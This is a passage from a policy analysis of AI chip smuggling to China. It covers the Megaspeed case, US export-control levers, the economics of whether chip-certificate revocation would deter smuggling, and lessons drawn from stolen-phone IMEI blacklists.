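| **United Arab Emirates** | A 2021 law covers goods that could aid weapons programs; US licenses have governed AI chip imports since 2023 | Large approved purchases with security conditions |

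Malaysia's permit is the only local rule in the table written with AI chips in mind. It covers chips leaving the country, and doesn't appear to stop a Malaysian cloud provider from buying smuggled chips and renting them out in Johor. The trade ministry said on 13 November 2026 that companies linked to the Megaspeed affair had not been cleared. According to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026), the ministry was trying to find out whether they had brought chips into Malaysia and, if so, whether they had re-exported them lawfully.

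Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said that his country's inquiry into whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law is separate from the American one. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), Wong said an earlier investigation of the company's former chief executive had found no basis for further prosecution because the chips only passed through Singapore. A trading hub that takes this view can be useful to smugglers even if it enforces its own laws.

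Indonesian police searched PT Megaspeed International Indonesia for Nvidia chips and found empty server racks but no GPUs (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The hardware may never have arrived. The raid shows that a country with weak export laws will sometimes help when a foreign agency, here the FBI, asks, but the FBI had to know where to send the police.

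Thailand has attracted attention mostly for chip rentals. In the summer of 2026, a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of accessing banned chips remotely through an unnamed party there. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS's enforcement staff then began compiling two lists: countries with black markets that send chips into China, and countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. At the time, the black markets were illegal but the remote use was not.

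The Emirates show that a country can rely on American enforcement before the chips arrive. Dubai has long been a transit point for goods on their way to Iran and Russia. But a few large, state-linked companies buy most of the country's AI chips, and they want many more. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let one of them, G42, buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met strict security and reporting requirements. A company waiting for its next license has a strong reason to refuse a few hundred smuggled chips, unlike a small cloud in Bangkok that never expected a license.

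### What Megaspeed bought and what the authorities suspect

Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang) founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company as a partner within four days, and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 to $50,000 each, that would be roughly 80,000 to 130,000 accelerators. The *Journal* also reported that Megaspeed arranged nearly $12 billion in orders for chips "destined for" Chinese companies, which could mean chips sent to China or chips in data centers abroad that Chinese companies would rent. Megaspeed's subsidiaries have also been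 accused of helping send hundreds of thousands of processors into China.

A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the chronology. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. No charges against Megaspeed are known.

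*美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese article, summarizes reports by *The New York Times* and Bloomberg that the Commerce investigation stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025. Commerce and Justice describe the handover to Justice as a normal step. Their joint statement doesn't settle whether the investigation stalled, because it gives no date for anything that happened after June 2025.

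Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and found no violations. Nvidia has called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". Yet Nvidia had stopped selling to the company, and the Malaysian ministry was still investigating 11 months after Megaspeed cited its inspection. Even if an inspection finds the chips in place, they can be moved afterwards.

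### What turned up in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a large Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Bloomberg based the report on papers the companies had filed with Chinese regulators to secure financing.

One of them, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72 as collateral for a bank loan of about $14 million, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026). The machine is a rack of 72 GPUs that work as a single unit, and it can weigh more than 3,300 pounds. In 2025, analysts estimated its legal price at around $4 million, so the bank probably had other security. Bloomberg traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, by entering its serial number in a public warranty database.

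The second company, Shanghai Kezhan, used a GB200 server to obtain financing from a leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency. *英伟达Blackwell芯片现身上海关联数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, puts the deal at 90 million yuan, or about $13 million. It says the filings also list H200s, which had passed through several owners. Some H200s in China are lawful, so the Blackwells are stronger evidence of diversion.

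The evidence linking the chips to Megaspeed is weaker than the evidence that they are there. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reports that Alice Huang controls the Tokyo firm that owns most of Kezhan, and Megaspeed had business with the project. But Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed sent any hardware to the site. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Nobody has publicly shown how the rack got from Gigabyte to Shanghai.

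### Where a status check could have mattered

A check at the time of sale would have found nothing wrong, because Megaspeed was an approved partner and the new chips being shipped to it would have had valid certificates.

Nvidia's first real opportunity to act came in June 2025, when it had just given investigators its records and stopped selling to Megaspeed. It could have sent a signed challenge to each chip it had already sold the company, then asked Megaspeed about any that didn't respond. It could also have listed all of those chips, but it had no proof that any particular one had been diverted, and revoking them all would have punished Megaspeed's lawful tenants on suspicion.

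The same test could help Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. A signed answer from every chip, timed by a nearby server, would be much harder to dispute than a spreadsheet of serial numbers. Older chips would need to be in confidential mode for the test.

A data center that rents out space could also have asked for signed answers. If the one in the Indonesian case had demanded them every month, it would have known the racks were empty long before the police arrived.

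A status check has little effect once a chip reaches Shanghai. Nvidia could probably use the rack's serial number to identify its 72 GPUs and revoke their certificates, but neither the Shanghai data center nor the lender would have any reason to check them. According to Raw Story, the filings suggest that some Chinese lenders knew the equipment was restricted and lent against it anyway. Revocation would matter only if the rack left China, for example if Shuoyao defaulted and the bank sold it to a dealer in Dubai whose customers check certificates.

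### Reaching a neocloud from outside

| Lever | Used by early December 2026? | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| **US export licenses** | Yes, for five countries since 19 November | Nvidia halted server shipments to four of them |
| **Nvidia's own supply** | Yes, against Megaspeed in June 2025 | Stopped direct sales, but not the use of chips already delivered |
| **BIS listing** | Yes, against Megaspeed on 23 November | A data center operator cut ties |
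| **Finance** | Partly, through loan terms | Delays to some Asian loans, but Chinese lenders still accept the chips |
| **Maintenance** | Not known in this case | None |
| **Network links** | Not known over smuggled chips | None |

Besides limiting Chinese companies' rentals, the November rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. According to Stanciuc, Commerce had earlier shelved a draft rule that would have curbed sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

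The requirement also covers transfers within the five countries, according to Morrison Foerster. A Malaysian cloud would need an American license to sell its servers to another Malaysian cloud, even if the servers never left the country. That could slow the movement of revoked chips from careful hosts to careless ones, but only if somebody noticed the sale.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian neocloud nearby has to apply for one. This makes sense if the aim is to send chips to the companies least likely to lose them. Nothing suggests that the reports include each chip's device identity certificate, which would make them more useful because BIS would then know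 which chips to expect at which site.

The license requirement can weaken the threat of losing Nvidia's supply by reducing the number of lawful chips a cloud expects to buy. If a cloud has a 5% chance of being caught each year, the threat deters it only if it expects to buy about 25 lawful chips for every revoked one it hosts. A Thai neocloud with 100 revoked chips and plans to buy 3,000 lawful ones would refuse to keep the revoked ones. If it expected a license to allow only 1,000, it would do better to keep them. BIS could avoid this by granting licenses quickly to neoclouds that check their chips.

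On 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a license to receive American goods. The seven need a license for every item under US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't state that any occurred. Alibaba owns one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions. It calls the subsidiary's listing a mistake and plans to challenge it.

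The listing produced the closest known example of a host refusing a suspected diverter. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported on 3 December that DayOne Data Centers had cut ties with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. DayOne acted within ten days of the listing, but more than 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia's "no sell" list was private and had no visible effect on other companies, while the public list gave DayOne a reason to cut ties and a way to justify doing so.

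DayOne refused a customer rather than specific chips. If Speedmatrix kept servers in DayOne's buildings, it can move them elsewhere, and the next landlord will see only the name on the lease. That name is easy to change. A BIS rule of September 2025 would have automatically extended listings to companies at least half owned by a listed company, but the agency suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, BIS has to list each affiliate by name, so a new subsidiary starts out unlisted. A chip's certificate would stay the same even if its owner changed names.

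Even identifying the affiliates is difficult. BIS listed three of the seven companies as located in Malaysia, but the Malaysian authorities recognize only two, according to 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026). The company they don't recognize may be PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company.

Enforcing export rules through banks has worked where the banks are exposed to American law. Loan terms already require some Asian data centers to comply with US export rules. But a neocloud can do without a bank loan if its tenants pay in advance, and Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) describes billion-dollar prepayments for computing rentals connected to the listed companies. The Treasury could also cut a company off from dollar payments, but it isn't known to have done so to any neocloud over smuggled chips.

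Withholding maintenance may become a more effective enforcement tool as machines grow more complicated. Independent shops in Shenzhen can repair single GPUs, but a GB300 rack also depends on liquid cooling and thousands of high-speed connections. Its owner may struggle to find parts or trained engineers without help from Nvidia or the rack's builder, although someone in Shanghai evidently accepted that risk.

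Cutting network links would be the bluntest response. A cloud with foreign tenants needs carriers to reach the rest of the internet, and a few of those carriers are American. Two of them, Cogent and Lumen, stopped serving Russia in March 2022 after it invaded Ukraine, but Russian traffic mostly moved to other routes. A cloud in Bangkok could similarly switch to an Asian carrier. Its lawful tenants would lose service in the meantime, which is hard to justify over a few racks of chips.

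In the November rule, BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips, though it has not yet punished any country this way. For Malaysia, which has attracted billions of dollars of data center investment, losing access to new chips would cost far more than inspecting the existing ones.

### Pressure from China and from host governments

China's government objected to the November rule within a day. *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (蔺, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's law in another's territory. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but didn't say what they would be, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*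 (Global Times, 2026).

The threat is credible because China has already won a concession. In November 2025, the United States suspended its rule on affiliates as part of a truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals that electronics and weapons makers need. Chinese pressure is therefore partly why a listed neocloud can start again under a new name.

A neocloud that helps enforce another country's rules can also break Chinese law. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids any organization or individual to help carry out another country's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or companies, and the injured party can sue in a Chinese court. Separate rules from the same year let the commerce ministry forbid compliance with particular foreign laws. When BIS warned against using Huawei's Ascend chips in May 2025, the ministry replied that anyone who helped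 enforce the warning might be breaking Chinese law.

Suppose a Singaporean neocloud cancels a Chinese company's rental because it can't get an American license. The tenant could sue in Shanghai. The neocloud can probably ignore the judgment if it has no staff, bank account or customers in China, but not if it gets half its revenue from Chinese tenants.

A check on chips should carry less legal risk than a check on customers, because the neocloud would refuse a revoked chip no matter who wanted to rent it. A Chinese court might still reject that distinction if nearly all the revoked chips belonged to Chinese companies. The neocloud would have a stronger case if the maker had revoked the chips over theft or fraud, which are also crimes in China, rather than over a breach of American export rules.

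A host government may accept that smuggling harms its country's reputation and still object to an American company deciding which machines local businesses can use. In Malaysia, for example, a revocation list would be easier to defend if officials could see the evidence and hear appeals from Malaysian owners. Local police could then also report stolen chips to the maker, so the list would serve Malaysia as well as the United States.

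Countries could avoid the dispute by using Chinese chips, but this is still difficult. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and the government distanced itself from the announcement within about a day. This suggests that the government still cared more about access to Nvidia's chips.

### Where refused chips would go

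If careful clouds refused revoked chips, the chips' owners would try to sell them to clouds that don't check, which economists call *displacement*. The buyers would ask for a discount, because a revoked chip is harder to resell and might lose some tenants. Smugglers would stop only if the discount exceeded their profit margin.

Let *C* be what a smuggler pays for a server, *K* the cost of moving it, including payment for the risk, and *S* the price it fetches when nobody checks. With a discount *d*, smuggling stops paying when

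*d* > 1 − (*C* + *K*) / *S*.

If a smuggler buys a server for $400,000 and spends $100,000 moving it, they need to sell it for $500,000 to break even. Epoch AI's price range for smuggled servers is $600,000 to $800,000. The trade becomes unprofitable at a discount of more than 17% from the low end of that range, or more than 38% from the high end.

The maker will usually revoke a chip after the smuggler has been paid, so the loss falls on the buyer. The smuggler suffers only if buyers expect revocation and offer less from the start. If *q* is the chance that the maker will revoke the chip and *l* is the share of its value that the buyer would then lose, the discount should be about

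*d* = *q* × *l*.

The table sets *q* at 25%, the share of diversion that Epoch AI assumes becomes known. The values of *l* are the author's guesses.

| Buyer | Value lost if the maker revokes (*l*) | Discount the buyer would want |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese AI lab with its own building** | 0% | None |
| **Small cloud with local tenants who don't check** | 20% | 5% |
| **Small cloud that relies on marketplaces that check** | 70% | 17.5% |
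| **Dealer who can sell only to careful buyers** | 100% | 25% |

Only the last two discounts would eliminate the profit on a $600,000 server, and none would on an $800,000 one. Smugglers also have no need to offer other customers a discount as long as Chinese labs will buy every server at full price.

At present, then, refusal would mostly move chips elsewhere. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, careful providers would turn away about 3,700 chips, which would add 0.8% to the supply of smuggled chips in China. If the price fell by the same percentage, a $600,000 server would sell for less than $5,000 below its current price, far less than the $100,000 drop needed to stop the trade.

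The move could even defeat the purpose of the export rules. If the Polish neocloud in the earlier example sold its 80 smuggled B300s to a broker, chips that had served hospitals might end up training models in Shanghai. Keeping the chips off would prevent that, but a provider that paid $50,000 per chip in good faith may find the loss hard to accept.

The maker or a government could buy such chips back, though no such scheme is known to exist. Buying 3,700 at full price would cost about $185 million. That is less than 2% of the annual trade in servers through third countries, which Nanos and colleagues value at $11 billion. To avoid becoming a new customer for smugglers, the buyer would have to pay each owner only once, and only in return for the invoices and the name of whoever sold them the chips.

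Careless clouds could undercut careful ones only slightly. If a cloud bought a revoked B300 for $10,000 less than a clean one and rented it out 80% of the time for four years, it would save about 36 cents per rented hour, or 5% of the late-November rent. Few hospitals or universities would move to an unknown cloud for that. The tenants most likely to move are those that careful clouds won't serve.

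Refusal would deter smuggling where smugglers depend on buyers who check whether chips have been revoked, which is more likely for chips sold in Europe or the Gulf than in China. Faster revocation would also help, because a smuggler who still held a server when the maker revoked it would bear the loss.

A lower premium in China would help most. If Chinese buyers could legally buy more H200s or get better domestic chips, a smuggled server might sell for only $520,000. A 4% discount would then be enough to make smuggling it unprofitable, and even the small cloud with local tenants would demand a larger one.

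## What blacklists of stolen phones show

The closest large precedent for refusing revoked chips is the blacklist of stolen phones. Mobile networks in many countries refuse to connect handsets on the list. British networks were already checking it when reported phone thefts in London rose by a quarter between 2023 and 2024. Most of the stolen phones went abroad, often to countries whose networks don't check the list.

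### How a phone gets onto the list

Every phone has a 15-digit serial number, called an IMEI, which it sends to a mobile network when it connects. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs a shared register of numbers to block. A victim normally reports a theft to their network, which cuts the phone off and can add its number to the register. Manufacturers, insurers and resellers approved by GSMA can also add phones, according to GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026).

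Only operators that commit to checking phones continually and blocking the listed ones can download the list. They receive regular files with the latest changes. The specification sets no interval for these, but its older file format allows up to nine updates a day, so a network in Lisbon could block a phone within hours of its theft in Madrid. GSMA's *Mobile devices* says the association encourages operators to take part but does not require it.

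Each entry has a reason code, such as "stolen or lost" or "faulty or broken". The closest code to diversion is "fraudulently obtained", because in both cases the seller hands over the goods willingly. GSMA does not expect operators to download other countries' fraud entries, since countries define fraud differently. A blacklist of smuggled chips, which is still hypothetical, would face a harder version of this problem, because almost every country punishes theft but few treat a breach of American export rules as a crime under their own law.

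### Evidence from Latin America

Several Latin American countries built national blacklists to fight phone robbery. Peru passed a law creating a register of stolen phones in 2006 and ordered a stricter one in 2017. Yet its telecoms regulator, OSIPTEL, still counted several thousand stolen phones a day in the early 2020s. London, with about a quarter of Peru's population, had about 220 stolen a day in 2024. The register didn't end the trade in stolen phones, but these counts don't show how many phones thieves would have taken without it.

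A more hopeful figure comes from Dion Price, who runs Trustonic, a company that locks phones remotely for networks and shops. Price told a British parliamentary committee that theft, fraud and missed payments had affected 35% of the phones that one Mexican customer sold on credit, and that Trustonic cut this to less than 1% in 18 months (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). This is weak evidence about theft, because Price was promoting a product and the figure includes people who stopped paying. Trustonic's lock is also stronger than a blacklist, since it disables the phone on every network.

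Trustonic's method is still useful for chips. Its customers register each phone's IMEI before selling it, so if a lorryload disappears, Trustonic can lock every phone on the delivery list. A chipmaker that recorded which certificates were in each crate could blacklist a missing shipment just as quickly. Price added that when one company adopts the locks, thieves usually switch to its competitors after six to nine months, so the whole market has to join.

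### London from 2024 to 2026

London's Metropolitan Police recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025, according to its *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). It recorded 39,793 from January to August 2026, 19% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

The blacklist was in use throughout, so it can't explain the fall by itself. One change was heavier policing, with drones, fast electric bikes and twice as many officers in the West End. Another was iOS 26.4, a software update Apple released in 2026. Malwarebytes' *Stolen iPhones could soon be worth a lot less to thieves* (2026) explains that a thief who knew an iPhone's passcode could previously wipe the phone and sell it as new. Apple's Stolen Device Protection prevents this by requiring the owner's face or fingerprint, and the update turned it on by default, according to GMX.

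Apple also blocked illicit software that thieves had used to reset phones. Met commissioner Mark Rowley said thieves had failed to reset the vast majority of phones stolen in recent weeks, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026).

The geographic pattern of the fall suggests that policing mattered more, at least at first. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* gives the falls for January to May 2026 as both numbers and percentages, from which one can calculate the approximate totals.

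| | January–May 2025 | January–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Westminster** | 9,800 | 5,300 | −46% |
| **Rest of London** | 22,700 | 20,500 | −10% |
| **All London** | 32,500 | 25,800 | −21% |

Two-thirds of the fall in thefts was in Westminster, which includes most of the West End. But Apple changed its software worldwide, so the update alone should have reduced thefts across the city. Thieves may also take some months to learn that a phone has become harder to sell, so later figures will be a better test of Apple's changes.

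### Networks that don't check

The Metropolitan Police gave Apple the details of 4,177 stolen iPhones to find out where they had gone. According to the force's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts*, 84% later connected to Apple's network, and 80% of those did so overseas. About two-thirds of the sample therefore reappeared abroad, most often in Algeria, followed by China. Some may have connected only briefly, when somebody switched them on to see whether they were locked.

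Darren Scates, the Met's chief digital officer, told the committee that GSMA covers only about 10% of the world's network operators, with large gaps in Africa, the Middle East and the Far East. He was presumably counting operators that use the blacklist, because GSMA's more than 750 member operators make up well over 10% of the world's mobile networks. He thought most stolen phones now went abroad probably because blocking in Britain was fairly good. If some cloud providers refuse a smuggled chip, it could likewise go to one that doesn't check.

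Exporting stolen phones is profitable. The Metropolitan Police's *Met dismantles suspected smuggling gang in UK’s largest phone theft crackdown* describes a gang suspected of sending up to 40,000 phones to China in a year. Street thieves received up to £300 for each handset, and some handsets sold in China for as much as $5,000, far more than a new one costs in London. GMX attributes the higher prices to foreign phones not having the usual Chinese government restrictions. Smuggled chips also sell at a premium in China.

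### Copied numbers and wrong listings

An IMEI is easy to read, and on some phones a thief can change it with software. If the thief copies the IMEI of a legitimate owner's phone, the stolen phone passes a blacklist check. If a network later blocks that number, it may cut off the legitimate owner too. The GSMA has a reason code for IMEIs copied into several phones. Many modern phones have more than one IMEI, so a network that blocks only one of them may leave the phone usable.

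Wrong listings can be slow to correct. Only the organization that listed a phone can remove the entry, so an insurer can't undo a network's mistake. A single record can list a range of up to 500 consecutive numbers, so one typing error could block hundreds of lawful phones. A chip blacklist that accepted entries for whole shipments would carry a similar risk.

There is little public evidence on how often networks block the wrong phone. Vodafone told the Met that it saw no significant abuse of the British system and could unblock a phone if necessary. This is reassuring, but it is second-hand, includes no numbers, and concerns deliberate abuse rather than honest mistakes.

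### The argument over Apple and Google

Since October 2023 the Metropolitan Police has asked Apple and Google to refuse their online services to any phone whose IMEI is on the stolen list. If they did, a stolen phone taken to Algeria would lose much of its value even if the local networks still connected it. Members of Parliament questioned both companies about this in June 2025.

Apple's Gary Davis warned that a criminal could pretend to own somebody else's phone and have it blocked, perhaps for blackmail. He said that more than 1,000 people a month already try to impersonate Apple's customers to get their data or delete their accounts. He also argued that blocking would not affect the trade in spare parts, but accepted that it might be "a natural next step". Apple said in its *Written Evidence* (2025), submitted the same month, that it was considering how to block phones.

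Google's Simon Wingrove said a victim can already lock a phone through their Google account, and that the lock survives a reset. Wingrove pointed out that the networks had built the IMEI list for their own use. The industry would need to agree on how Google could use it safely, and Wingrove was open to discussing that.

Kit Malthouse, a committee member and former policing minister, suggested that the companies profit when victims buy new phones and when foreign buyers use the stolen ones. Davis denied this. According to The Independent, the committee also doubted that thieves mainly wanted parts, citing a police figure that 78% of stolen devices later went back online. Price said only 7% to 9% of stolen phones worldwide end up as parts. That share could grow as locks improve, since the parts can be worth more than the phone, according to Apple.

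Fear of malicious blocking seems a good reason to require proof, such as a police report, rather than a reason not to block. Davis was willing to keep discussing blocks based on police reports. Mobile UK, the British networks' trade body, called blocking phones abroad a "necessary step", according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*.

The eventual agreement between Apple and the Met, announced in June 2026, was more limited. The Met sends Apple the identifiers of stolen phones, and Apple can tell the Met whether anyone tries to reactivate them. Neither has announced that Apple will block phones by IMEI. In October 2026 the Met was still asking the government to consider legislation.

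Criminals have also adapted. The Met says they increasingly pose as trusted organizations to trick or threaten victims into revealing the passwords that unlock their phones. If chipmakers revoked certificates over smuggling, criminals would have a similar reason to deceive or bribe the staff who could restore the certificates.

### How accelerators differ

| | Phones | Accelerators | Does the difference favor a chip blacklist? |
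|---|---|---|---|
| **Devices in use** | Billions | Tens of millions at most | Yes |
| **Value of each** | £300–£400 when stolen in London | About $50,000 for a B300 with its share of the server | Partly |
| **Identity** | A number that software can copy | A secret key that signs a new challenge | Yes |
| **Need for a network** | Calls and mobile data need one | Needs power and cooling, but no outside connection | No |
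| **Service providers** | More than 750 operators in GSMA alone | Five companies own 71% of computing power | Yes, but they hold few diverted chips |
| **Use without a provider** | Limited, over Wi-Fi | Full, in a private server room | No |
| **Who reports the loss** | The victim | Often nobody | No |

The clearest advantage accelerators have over phones is a stronger identity, since a chip's secret key is much harder to copy than a phone's IMEI. A chip's high value makes a careful check worthwhile, but it also justifies more effort to defeat the check.

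Chip smugglers also have higher costs than phone thieves. A phone that costs £1,000 to £1,300 new sells on the street for about 70% less, and the thief still profits because the phone cost nothing. A chip smuggler has to buy the server first, so by the earlier estimate a price fall of 17% to 38% would wipe out the profit. A chip blacklist could therefore stop some smuggling with a much smaller fall in price, if it lowered what Chinese buyers would pay.

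Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst, told the committee that gangs might respond to lower prices by stealing more phones. This objection to phone blocking doesn't apply to AI chips, because smugglers buy their servers, and a smuggler who loses money on each server has no reason to buy more.

The greatest disadvantage of refusing to host a revoked chip is that it works just as well if its owner runs it privately. By contrast, a phone that no network will connect can still run apps over Wi-Fi, but it is a poor substitute for a working phone.

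Chips are also less likely than stolen phones to be put on a blacklist. The victim of a phone theft wants the phone blocked and can usually identify it. When a shell company buys servers and sells them to a Chinese AI lab, both sides get what they wanted, so neither reports the sale. Stolen servers are an exception, because their owner has a reason to report them and probably has the serial numbers.

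Apple can also refuse to activate an iPhone in any country, because the phone contacts Apple when somebody sets it up after a reset. Nvidia has promised not to build this kind of control into its chips, and an accelerator needs no permission to start. A chip blacklist would therefore work more like the networks' list than like Apple's lock.
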